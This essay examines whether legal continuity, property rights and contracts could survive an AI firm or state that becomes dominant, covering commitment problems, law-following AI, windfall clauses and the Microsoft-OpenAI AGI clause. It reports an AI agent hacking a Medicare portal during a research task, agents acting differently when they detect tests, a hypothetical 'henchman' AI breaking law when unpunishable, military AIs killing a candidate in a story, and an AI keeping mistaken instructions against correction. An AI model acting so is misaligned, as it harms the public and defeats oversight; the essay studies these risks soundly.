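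For example, Forethought suggests the project might then be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a similar system. It could also hand power back, for instance by publishing the model or giving it to elected leaders. But courts and legislatures would keep their authority only if the project chose to let them.

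How likely an AI project is to become dominant depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much the project needs outsiders. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become dominant, because its government is stronger and could take it over first.

History offers some support for the idea that a government could still bind such a firm. Carvalho recalls that Henry Ford's factories switched from making cars to making bombers during the Second World War. This created a great deal of military power, but the American government gained that power, and Ford didn't become its rival. A firm's factories strengthen whoever controls the territory they are in, at least while armed people can enter the factories and take them over.

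The argument depends on the government recognising the danger in time, and a firm could delay that by hiding its progress or winning over officials. Forethought expects that if a private company comes first, its government will probably intervene, hastily creating a state project without involving other countries. The firm would not escape the law, because the state would control it, but whether its shareholders kept anything would depend on the terms of the takeover.

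Forethought prefers that a coalition of democracies run the project from the start, under a temporary agreement that they would later renegotiate. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because if votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating large numbers of digital citizens. The note is explicitly unfinished, and its recommendations are based only on the risk of an accidental world government.

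### Acting before the balance shifts

A government that expects to lose control of a firm has a reason to act while it still can. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) explains how a shift in power can lead two sides to fight even when both know that fighting is wasteful. The side that is growing stronger would like to avoid a fight by promising to share its future gains, but the promise is hard to believe because that side could break it once it has the upper hand.

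Suppose that a government and a firm divide an output of 100 a year for two years. A fight would destroy a fifth of the output in both years and give the winner the rest. The government would win a fight now with a probability of 80%, so fighting is worth

0.8 × (80 + 80) = 128

to it. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 10%. A fight over the second year's output would then be worth 0.1 × 80 = 8, so the firm would not need to offer more than that. Even if the firm handed over everything in the first year, the government would end up with at most 108. It therefore attacks at once.

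A deal that gave the firm 60 and the government 140 would be better for both than a fight, from which the firm expects only 32. But the firm would have to pay at least 40 of the 140 in the second year, when it could get away with paying 8.

The result depends on how quickly power shifts. If the government's chance of winning fell only to 50%, the firm would have to offer it 40 in the second year. Waiting could then be worth as much as 140 to the government, and the two could agree. Legal continuity is therefore easier to maintain when a firm grows slowly, even if it ends up just as dominant.

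The same reasoning applies between countries. Forethought warns that states left out of the first AGI project might steal its models, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres. It recommends giving them large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Credibility matters here for the reason Powell gives.

Governments could also misjudge a firm's progress, and either act too late or seize a company that would never have become dominant. Forecasts in 2026 vary enough that officials could find one to justify either mistake.

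### Protecting the firm from the state

A government strong enough to bind a firm could also take it over. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be more vulnerable to takeover than arms manufacturers, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in important electoral districts. An AGI company might earn enormous profits with few employees, and the public might blame it for lost jobs, so few voters would defend it.

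He proposes several protections for shareholders:

- Political leaders promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes, preferably in laws and treaties.
- Rich and influential people in many countries own shares and would oppose a seizure.
- The company keeps data centres and copies of its models abroad, where its home government cannot easily take them.
- Several countries hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres stop working if too few of them keep sending approval.

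Nine countries could each send a signed message at regular intervals, and the data centres would run only if at least four messages arrived, so no single country could stop them. But if the home government seized the company, six of the nine could shut the data centres down by withholding their messages until their investors got their rights back.

Promises are the weakest of these devices, because a government cannot bind its successors. A new president can drop a pledge, and a new legislature can repeal a law. Treaties are not much safer in the United States. Bostrom explains that if Congress passes a law contradicting an earlier treaty, US courts apply the later law, and the other country has no remedy in those courts. In his most relevant example, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing in 1943 and 1944 to share nuclear technology, even after the war. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off,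 and Britain had to build its own atomic bomb at great expense.

Bostrom thinks ordinary property rights are harder to override than treaties. The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires a fair procedure and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can go to court to enforce it. Only another amendment could remove this protection. This gives investors more assurance than a pledge does, but it depends on the government obeying court rulings.

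Compensation would also become harder to pay as the firm grew. Suppose a dominant firm made a profit of $20 trillion a year and investors valued it at ten times that. The fair price would be $200 trillion, about 1.7 times world output in 2025. No government could pay that from taxes on the rest of the economy. A government could instead give the former owners bonds backed by the firm's future profits, but they would then depend on the state that had just taken their shares to pay them.

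Keys and foreign data centres may be more reliable because they don't depend on anyone keeping a promise, but they can still fail. A government that occupied a data centre might replace the equipment that checks for the messages, and a host country might seize the machines for itself.

Most of these protections also make it harder to enforce the law against the firm. A company with assets in ten countries is difficult to expropriate, but also difficult to punish. Lawmakers who own its shares may oppose a justified fine as well as an unjust seizure. Bostrom likes that both the company and the government would have to approve a dangerous step, whereas in a state project the government alone would decide. This double check works only while each side is strong enough to refuse the other, so if a scheme made the firm perfectly safe from the state, only the firm itself could stop a dangerous step.

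The shared keys are a partial exception, since they could restrain both sides. Countries could agree to withhold their messages if the government seized the firm or if the firm ignored a court ruling. In Powell's terms, the keys would preserve some of the weaker side's power after the balance had shifted, making a promise of later payment easier to believe. The keys would stop working once the AI could run on machines that didn't check for the messages.

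### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Government control of the firm would help ordinary owners only if the government still protected them. Carvalho doubts that it would. He expects governments that need growth and fear foreign rivals to give AI companies a separate, looser legal regime. With that advantage, the companies could buy up energy, logistics and much else, until security concerns drew them into the state's security apparatus. One small group would then control both the government and the firm, so it would matter much less whether the government could bind the firm.

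Carvalho argues that throughout history, those with wealth and power have depended on the people who worked for them. Advanced economies built welfare states partly to prevent revolutions. Once robots do the work and the fighting, a country's wealth and military strength no longer depend on its population, so the elite would have a reason to cut public education and no reason to pay for a basic income. He considers this catastrophe unlikely, and says that how concentrated the economy becomes depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading AI companies.

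A government has less financial incentive to fund schools when machines do most of the work. Suppose a state collects 60 a year in wage taxes, and would collect only 48 without public schools. The schools cost 10 and raise revenue by 12, so they pay for themselves. Now suppose machines do most of the work, and wage taxes bring in 4 with the schools and 3.2 without them. The schools still cost 10 but raise revenue by only 0.8. A government that cared only about revenue would close them. The same calculation applies to courts that settle disputes among people who produce almost nothing.

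Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose their influence over institutions without a coup or an AI that seeks power. Institutions serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to run them. As companies and governments replace workers and officials with AI one decision at a time, they need people less. When people earn less, they also have less money with which to influence politics, and the resulting laws may protect their incomes even less.

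Democracies are a counterexample to the simplest version of this argument. Retired people often cost the state more than they pay in tax, yet governments look after them, partly because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it kept looking after its citizens once the state had another source of income. So a government may go on protecting people it doesn't need, as long as they can still vote it out and soldiers and officials will obey the winner.

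Obedient AI soldiers and officials would weaken that proviso. A government could also come to depend on the dominant firm instead of its voters. If the firm supplied 90% of tax revenue, ministers who lost its goodwill could soon be unable to pay pensions, so they might hesitate to enforce a pensioner's claim against the firm.

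## Could the dominant AI be built to obey the law?

The inconsistency objection rests on the premise that law binds an actor only if others can punish it. An AI might be bound in another way, because its makers can try to shape its motives. If they trained it to obey court orders regardless of the consequences of refusing, it might keep obeying them even after outside enforcers became too weak to punish it. This is the strongest answer to the objection, because it would give the AI the motive to obey that critics say it would lack.

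Legal philosophers have long distinguished two attitudes to law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 of a "bad man" who cares only about the penalties he can expect. H. L. A. Hart described people who take an "internal point of view", meaning that they use legal rules as standards for judging their own and other people's conduct. A company that trains an AI has at least some influence over which attitude the AI takes, whereas no state can choose its ruler's attitude.

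### A duty to refuse

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should require AI agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer to have something like Hart's attitude. A law-following agent would be loyal to its user, but it would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. An "AI henchman" would be just as loyal but would obey the law only when that served its user. It could still be cautious, just as drug smugglers keep to the speed limit because they could lose the whole cargo in a traffic stop.

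Suppose a fraud would earn a firm £10 million and the penalty is £40 million. If the firm has a 50% chance of having to pay, the expected penalty is £20 million and a henchman won't commit the fraud. If the firm grows so powerful that the chance falls to 10%, the expected penalty is £4 million and the henchman will commit it. A law-following AI would refuse in both cases. A henchman therefore stops obeying the law as its owner becomes dominant, which is when everyone else most needs it to obey.

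The agent would have legal duties, though it need not have rights. People who deployed an agent willing to break the law for them could be liable for it, and the state would have to test agents before using them for sensitive government work. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, call it essential to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power. *Law-Following AI* illustrates why with a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by withholding medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages. But an AI warden is not a "person" under the relevant American statute, and the state may be immune, so the prisoner might get nothing.

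O'Keefe and colleagues care most that an agent obey central parts of constitutional and criminal law, and basic tort law, which covers injuries such as those caused by negligence. They don't insist that it obey every law, and jaywalking matters much less to them. They would also let an agent run some legal risk, since it is often unclear how a court will apply a rule. O'Keefe's 2022 post *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure* had already limited the idea of law-following AI to "some defined set of human-originating rules".

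Legal continuity depends heavily on which rules the AI is trained to follow. Failing to pay a bond is usually a breach of contract, not a crime or a tort. An AI trained only on the short list might never hurt anyone and still stop paying its owner's creditors. To protect today's financial claims, the list would have to include contract and property law, and the AI would have to treat them as seriously as the law against theft.

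Hanson preferred law to values as a way to protect people's property. *Law-Following AI* prefers law because it is more legitimate. Elected legislatures pass laws and courts settle disputes about what they mean, whereas an AI's values come mostly from the staff of the company that trained it.

### Whether the training would hold

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably follow any given set of rules. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) questions whether developers can build lasting legal compliance into capable agents.

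An incident in June 2026 supports these doubts. An agent made by the American company OpenAI hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI infuriated officials by taking months to disclose the breach, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

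*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published the month before, mentions the general problem of an AI that uses criminal means to carry out an innocuous command. The Medicare breach shows that agents in 2026 could cross a legal limit in the course of ordinary work, though one case doesn't show how often they do. The delay is also worrying, because a court can't act on a breach that nobody has reported to it, and outsiders may have to rely on the AI's maker to report it.

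Researchers have begun to test more systematically whether AI agents engage in insider trading, write deceptive marketing or use copyrighted material without permission (Kolt, 2026, *Superintelligence and Law*). Telling an agent to comply with the relevant law sometimes improves the results. But agents can often detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

Anyone who wants to rely on a dominant AI would struggle to verify that it would obey the law. As long as punishment is likely, a law-following AI behaves much like a clever henchman, an AI that would commit crimes if it could get away with them. No test can fully recreate a world in which the AI could get away with anything, so its makers would have to infer what it would do there from how it responds to smaller temptations, or from what they could learn about its inner workings. Other AIs could help check it, but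 people would then have to trust those AIs.

In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) prefer to give AI systems incentives to obey the law. They argue that threats won't deter an AI that already expects people to switch it off, because it has nothing to lose. If it could own property, the threat of a fine would give it a reason to obey. This might work even on an AI whose training had gone wrong, but not if the AI also had more coercive power than the state.

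### Lawyer, judge and enforcer

Most of Kolt's paper concerns what happens to the legal system when AIs take over more of its work. A start-up's AI agent might be subject to law when it collects data from websites and ought to respect their terms. It would use the law when it bought more data under a contract or sued a seller who failed to deliver. Other AIs would make and enforce law by drafting statutes, deciding cases and issuing fines. Some of this has begun. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some American federal judges have used it for research and drafting opinions.

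The AI's different roles conflict, because an AI that writes the law as well as obeying it can write rules that suit it. Kolt gives the example of an AI that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations so that it and other AIs can trade more freely. There is already a mild precedent, since several Claude models helped write what Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, the document that guides how its AI behaves.

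Rules drafted by AIs could fail Lon Fuller's requirements for law, such as clarity and stability. Kolt warns that AIs could change the rules faster than people could learn them, or justify them with reasoning that people couldn't follow. The rules could also demand precautions that no human could take.

An independent judge has no stake in the case and doesn't take orders from either side. If two neighbours argued over a fence, a single AI could perhaps represent both and decide the case fairly, as long as it had no interest in the result. But it could not be independent in a case against itself, or in a case against its owner if it took the owner's orders.

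Independence also helps courts to correct mistakes. Suppose that a trial judge decides one case in ten wrongly, and an appeal judge overlooks one in ten of those mistakes. If the appeal judge's oversights have nothing to do with the trial judge's errors, the share of cases that end with an uncorrected mistake is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1%. If both judges are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the appeal judge overlooks every mistake and the share stays at 10%. Kolt calls this kind of uniformity a "legal monoculture". It could extend to the statute itself, if the same model had drafted it, and to the lawyers on both sides.

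Human judges would help, but they could become too powerful. If every AI immediately followed the latest ruling, one eccentric judge could change how the whole economy worked. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three judges, drawn at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law that governs AIs. The judges would still need to understand the evidence, and if only the dominant AI could explain it to them, their rulings would not be very independent of that AI.

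### Three hard cases

Suppose the owners of a dominant firm want to stop paying its bonds. They could get the law changed by lawful means and then order the firm's AI to stop the payments. A law-following AI would refuse to bribe or threaten legislators, but it could draft a bill, write persuasive advertisements and plan a legal campaign. If the legislature then cancelled the bonds, the AI would stop the payments. This would break legal continuity, though the rule of law might survive.

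A constitution that protects property would make the owners' task harder, because the AI should refuse to act on a statute that violates it. The AI might also have to wait two years before acting on any law that cancelled existing claims. This would give voters a chance to repeal the law, but it would also delay good reforms.

Unlike a firm, a government can issue binding interpretations of the laws its AI must obey. An American president's interpretations bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI should ever refuse to follow one. If the AI never refused, a president could make almost any order lawful with a memorandum, but if it did refuse, a machine would be overruling an elected leader on a point of law. An AI that answered to no human would campaign for the laws it preferred, probably with better arguments than anyone else's.

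The law does not cover many things a very capable AI might do. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally could. Schneier expected it to find new loopholes, including some that humans could not understand. A dominant AI might also do damage through billions of small decisions, each harmless and legal on its own.

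An AI with Hart's attitude might respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. That could close many loopholes, but somebody has to decide what the purpose is, and lawyers often disagree about it. If the AI decides, people would live under its judgement rather than under known rules. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that obeying the law is enough, and they would allow other constraints. One such constraint could require the AI to ask a legislature or court before doing anything both large and new. This would leave the decision with people, at least while they could understand the question.

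Building the AI to obey the law works best against an owner who tries to break it. Suppose a court orders the firm to pay its bondholders, and the chief executive tells the AI to hide the money. The AI would refuse, and if it also runs the accounts, the factories and the guards, she has nobody else to carry out the order. Even if she controls enough force to defeat every outside coalition, she can use it only for lawful purposes.

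The same could be true of a head of government. In a story in *Law-Following AI*, set in 2032, a president who fears losing an election secretly orders a team of military AIs to kill her opponent. They hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have a duty to disobey such an order, and some probably would. Law-following AIs would restore the check that disappears when a government replaces its soldiers and officials with obedient machines.

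Refusing to help is not always enough. If the chief executive tells the AI to do nothing, the bondholders still don't get paid. Kolt counts fulfilling positive legal obligations as part of aligning AI with law, so perhaps the AI should pay them against her wishes. But few people would want an AI to move money based on its own reading of the law. A safer rule might let it overrule its owner only to carry out a court's final order.

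### Who could rewrite the duty

An owner whose AI refuses to break the law may try to change the AI. In a private firm, the people who write the AI's guiding documents and train it could make that change. In its guiding document, OpenAI instructs its models to comply with applicable laws. Kolt points out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not include legal compliance among its "hard constraints", which are absolute rules. Both companies can revise these documents.

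Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that every AI company could in principle be required to begin its constitution with a section that overrides the rest. Kolt suggests that this section could require the AI to obey the law. A government could make the firm include this requirement only while it could still enforce its laws against the firm. The requirement might last longer if the AI also refused to help remove it, because the owner would then need engineers who could retrain the AI without its help. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss chips that would run only certified agents.

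If a state controls the AI, the legislature might define the AI's duty to obey the law, but the executive would probably run the data centres. A president or prime minister could then have the AI retrained in secret. To prevent this, any change could require the consent of several bodies, such as the legislature, the highest court and the opposition. Each would hold a key, as countries would in Bostrom's scheme.

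An AI that answered to no human would be the only one able to change its instructions. If it wanted to obey the law, it would have a reason to keep wanting to, since a changed version might break the law. If it misunderstood the law, it would have the same reason to keep its mistaken understanding, and nobody else could correct it.

Whether a law-following AI would give people the rule of law depends on whom it answers to. If it answered to the owner of a dominant firm or the head of a dominant state, it could hold that person to the law even when they wanted to break it, provided that they couldn't change its duty to obey the law on their own and that independent judges decided what the law meant. If it answered to no human, people would be relying on the AI's good conduct. A retired teacher with a bond might receive every payment on time, but if the AI misread her contract and then rejected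 the court's correction, she could do nothing about it.

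## Contracts with a party too strong to sue

A contract matters most when one side has done its part and the other has not. Suppose a mine delivers £50 million worth of copper to a manufacturer in March, and the manufacturer has until June to pay. Until then, the mine has only a promise. Unless someone has built the manufacturer's AI to keep its word, something else has to make the company pay.

### What makes a promise good

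The mine can sue for damages. English and American courts usually try to put the injured side where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract, which here means £50 million plus interest. When money would be a poor substitute, as with the sale of a particular house, a court may instead order the other side to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. A judge can fine or jail someone who ignores the order.

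Often the mine won't need a court to get paid. If the manufacturer defaulted, other suppliers would hear of it and ask for cash in advance. The manufacturer will also want more copper next quarter. And the mine may hold collateral, such as a deposit it can keep if the payment doesn't come.

If the manufacturer grew until it made most of the world's output, courts might still be able to collect from it. But the mine would probably buy its diggers, software and electricity from the same company, and might decide that £50 million wasn't worth the risk of losing them. The company would also have less reason to protect its reputation, because suppliers who distrusted it would have few other customers. The prospect of repeat business would protect the mine only until the company had its own mines.

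If the company also becomes coercively dominant, it can ignore a judgment against it. Collateral protects the mine longest, because the mine already holds it. But it has to be something the company can't take back, and it has to be large. A company that makes $1 trillion a year earns $1 billion in less than nine hours, so it would hardly notice losing a deposit of that size.

The trade that remains is mainly immediate exchange. The mine can unload each lorry as the payment for it arrives, provided that the company would rather pay than rob it. Credit is much harder to arrange. If the mine's owners see a one-in-five chance of default, they will want £62.5 million in June instead of £50 million now, and the higher price gives the company more reason to default.

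The dominant company can still lend safely to anyone, because it can make the mine deliver, but nobody can lend safely to it. A dominant state would be in the same position, and would have some legal basis for refusing to be sued. In Britain and the United States, people can sue the government over a contract only because legislation allows them to, and a legislature could repeal it.

### A promise to share a windfall

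In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) designed a contract for a company that might become this rich. An AI firm would promise, years in advance, to give away part of any extreme profits for the common good. Their indicative threshold is annual pre-tax profits of at least 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion at the 2025 level. When they wrote, only Saudi Aramco's profits exceeded 0.1% of world output, and Apple's were about 0.06%.

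Their illustrative schedule starts with small payments below the threshold, partly so that a firm which had been paying for years would find it hard to deny that it was bound:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

The rates work like tax brackets, so a firm with profits equal to 2% of world output would owe about 10% of them. If its profits equalled half of world output, it would owe, as a percentage of world output,

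(0.9 × 0.01) + (9 × 0.20) + (40 × 0.50) = 21.809

At the 2025 level that is about $25.8 trillion, or 44% of the firm's profits.

Signing costs little because the windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. The expected cost of the promise in 2019, after discounting at 10% a year and allowing for the 1% chance, is only $649 million. In return, the firm might get goodwill, keener recruits and some protection from expropriation. But if the windfall came, the yearly bill would be about 750 times that expected cost, and the firm would face an enormous commitment problem.

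Rival firms also have a reason to want the clause, as long as they believe in it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model firms that race to build a very powerful AI and move more slowly if they take more care. When every firm knows the others' capabilities, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster is

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the next firm, and e measures how bad a firm finds a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). With Δ at 0.2 and e at 0.8, the chance of avoiding disaster is 25%.

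Suppose the winner has to give three-quarters of the prize to causes that the firms value four-fifths as much as their own profits. Losing then hurts much less, so the effective value of e falls to about 0.24 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 85%. If the firms think the winner has only an even chance of paying, that chance is 37%. Most of the gain in safety therefore disappears if firms doubt the promise, even before anyone could break it.

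### Loopholes and lawyers

A firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would look for ways to avoid paying. It could book its profits in a subsidiary that hadn't signed, but the clause can cover the whole corporate group. It could pay the profits to shareholders first, but company law allows dividends only out of what is left after liabilities, including this one.

The firm could also sell the AI to one that hadn't signed the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller. That holds for a sale to strangers at full price. If the same people owned both firms, they would lose nothing by setting a low price, and the recipients would have to persuade a court that the sale defrauded them.

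Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, thought that such answers underestimate how hard a firm would search for a way out. He argued that a firm that made $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. Even if drafting the clause had cost $10 million, the firm could spend a million times as much. He could find no case with a ratio close to that. When McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel in Britain in 1990, it spent several million dollars against their £30,000 or so, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, though the judge upheld some of their claims.

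Leike said he made up his figures, and the $10 trillion is too high for the illustrative schedule. At 2025 world output, a firm with profits of $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion under that schedule, so it would lose money by spending more than that to escape one year's payment. Within that limit, it could still outspend the drafters by 200,000 to one.

O'Keefe was not convinced, partly because spending on lawyers has diminishing returns. After a certain point the result depends on the judge and the evidence. He thought it mattered more who would have to sue the firm. If the clause divided $2 trillion equally among everyone alive, each person would be owed about $240, and few would sue for that on their own. O'Keefe would name one recipient or a few, so that whoever had to sue would also collect the money. The contract could make the firm pay the recipient's legal costs. It could also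 turn its obligation into a security, which would probably be easier to enforce.

Someone willing to sue still needs a remedy that makes suing worthwhile. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a law student's analysis of how English courts would treat the clause, lists nine legal questions and marks only one, the lack of valuable remedies, as a definite problem with no easy fix.

The difficulty is clearest if the firm breaks the agreement before it has any windfall, for example by selling the rights to a half-finished AI to an outsider who knows nothing of the promise. An English court won't order the firm to break its contract with an innocent buyer, so the recipient can claim only damages, and the judge has to estimate what the lost chance of a windfall was worth. If the promised payments would have been worth $5 trillion and the true chance was 30%, the loss is $1.5 trillion. A judge who put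 the chance at 1% would award $50 billion, and one who thought it "remote speculation" would award nothing.

Suppose a dominant firm owes $2 trillion under a contract and sees a 20% chance that a court will make it pay in full and an 80% chance that it will pay nothing. Breaking the contract would cost it $420 billion on average, including $20 billion in legal fees. That is almost $1.6 trillion less than keeping the contract would cost.

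Better drafting would help somewhat. The two sides could agree that a panel of experts, not a judge, will value the lost chance, although the firm would want sceptics on the panel. They could also state that a windfall is a real possibility, but a court might strike that out as a penalty. The recipient should give something in return, because English courts won't order anyone to make a promised gift. The firm could promise a special class of shares instead of money, since courts are more willing to order delivery of something the recipient can't buy elsewhere.

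American law implies a duty to perform contracts in good faith, which would block some evasions. English courts have resisted such duties, so an English contract would need to list each forbidden manoeuvre. *England & Wales & Windfalls* also raises the unlikely possibility that, if many AI firms signed and publicised the clause, the competition authority could treat it as an agreement to restrain competition. The clause would then be void, and the firms would no longer be bound by it.

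### What better drafting cannot repair

All of these repairs assume that the firm will obey a judge's orders. That is a fair assumption for a firm with profits of 2% of world output, because its government could still collect what it owes. It's much less safe at 50%, when the government may depend on the firm. Under the illustrative schedule, the firm would owe about a tenth of its profits at 2% and more than two-fifths at 50%, so the firms that owe the largest share are also the hardest to sue.

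In their model of the race, Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to withdraw from the clause once they learn how capable their rivals are. But those firms are still competing and could still lose, so the finding doesn't show whether a winner would honor the clause. A firm that has already won no longer benefits from the clause, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might have gained the power to disrupt legal proceedings.

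A schedule with higher rates at the bottom and lower rates at the top would collect more while courts still worked, but fewer firms would sign it. The firm could also hand over assets early, so that the recipient would already own them instead of waiting for a payment.

If a state took over the firm, its legislature could cancel the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that other countries would object, because they would lose their share. An AI that answered to no human would not have signed the clause, so it would bind only the company that built the AI. If the AI had escaped the company's control and kept what it produced, the recipients might win their case, but the company would have no profits to share.

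### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract that depended on whether one of them built AGI. In 2019 Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, became the preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI" technology. The agreement later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the agreement defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

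Under a clause in their contract, Microsoft's rights would end if OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. According to Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, some Microsoft executives had thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but the company was so far behind in AI in 2019 that it agreed anyway. OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that could beat an advanced human programmer. Programming is only a small part of all valuable work, so a court might well have disagreed.

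The companies then changed the terms several times:

- In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, they added a test for "sufficient AGI". As The Decoder describes it, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights if OpenAI's board found that its AI could earn the maximum profits due to investors. The AI didn't have to earn them, but Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation. Microsoft's own maximum was $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, and California Insider reported that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which moved the threshold further away.
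- In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032, even after AGI. Its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end with AGI, and its access to secret research methods would end with AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- On 27 April 2026 the companies stopped using AGI as a trigger. Microsoft (2026) keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI can license others too. OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the share as 20% and notes that the companies did not disclose the cap.

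Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that only two months before the April change, the companies had said the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) also reads the new wording as the end of the clause.

The revisions moved steadily toward terms a court could apply. Judges would struggle to decide whether a machine outperforms people at most valuable work. A profit figure is easier to judge, though a forecast of what an AI could earn is still open to dispute. A panel at least takes the decision away from the party that benefits from it, and a date requires no expert. Companies that want a contract to survive a technological upheaval may do best to choose terms that don't refer to the upheaval.

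The bargaining also depended on each company needing the other. OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for its conversion into a more ordinary company, and Microsoft wanted continued access to the models. When OpenAI made a large deal with Amazon early in 2026, Microsoft complained but didn't sue. If OpenAI hadn't needed money or computers from anyone, it would have had little reason to renegotiate and could have declared AGI instead.

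Under the 2019 terms, such a declaration would have freed OpenAI from its main obligations just as it became powerful, leaving Microsoft with little to enforce. The 2026 terms require OpenAI to keep paying regardless of what it builds. They are better for Microsoft as long as courts can make OpenAI pay, but they depend more on those courts. Nobody has tested either version against a dominant company, so the episode is evidence about how to write such a contract, but not about whether a court could enforce it.

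Willison quotes a 2023 scenario by the columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and ends its relationship with them. The investors have no legal complaint. The AI then makes everyone so prosperous that nobody needs Microsoft products.

### One organisation and nobody to contract with

Levine's joke has a serious counterpart in economics. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy every service from one another. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out prices, negotiate and write a contract for each deal. An employer avoids much of this with one open-ended contract, under which the worker agrees, within limits, to do as the employer directs.

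Coase expected a firm to grow until arranging one more transaction internally cost as much as leaving it to the market or another firm. Growth normally stops because managers of very large firms lose track of what is going on and make more mistakes. An AI that ran as millions of cooperating copies might not have this problem, so it could keep absorbing its suppliers for much longer.

AI would also make markets cheaper to use, by finding sellers, drafting contracts and checking deliveries. Coase noted that most inventions lower both the cost of using markets and the cost of organising work inside a firm, and that firms grow or shrink depending on which falls more. One dominant organisation is therefore possible but not certain. If the economy instead consisted of small firms whose AIs bargained all day, there would be far more contracts than there are today.

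If the organisation did absorb everything, most contracts would disappear without anyone breaking the law, and most of commercial law would have nothing left to apply to. Today, wheat might go through four sales as it passes from a farmer to a miller, a baker, a shop and a customer. A company that owned the farm, the mill, the bakery and the shop would make only the last sale. It would honour its contracts with the old suppliers until they expired and then not renew them.

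The company would still need contracts with people who had something it lacked. It might lease land or buy minerals from their owners, and hire people for jobs where customers preferred a human. It would sell to consumers as long as they had money it wanted. Old promises to pay, such as bonds and pensions, would also remain until they fell due, though the company would get nothing new in return for paying them.

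If the dominant organisation were a state, officials could replace even consumer sales with rationing. An AI that answered to no human might not want anything people could sell.

Contracts between ordinary people would be the least affected. They would still rent rooms to each other, lend money to relatives and hire violin teachers, and a dominant party would have little to gain by interfering. But they would need courts for their disputes. Large companies now have a strong interest in courts that settle commercial cases quickly and predictably. If the only large company left had no one to sue and could not be sued, it would lose that interest, and ordinary people would have to find another way to keep the courts funded.

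## What shares, bonds, money and insurance would be worth

Most people would never sign a contract with a dominant firm, but they would depend on it through a pension fund, bank account, insurance policy or house. The value of these depends on financial markets as well as courts. Finance moves savings from people who don't need them yet to people who can use them, spreads risks, and puts a price today on things that may happen later.

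### Finance with one main owner

Today, a couple might save for retirement through a pension fund that lends their money to a battery maker. The loan is useful because the savers and the battery maker are different people. If one owner held 98% of the world's wealth, most investment would consist of that owner deciding how to spend its own money. Borrowing the remaining 2% from everyone else would hardly change what it could build.

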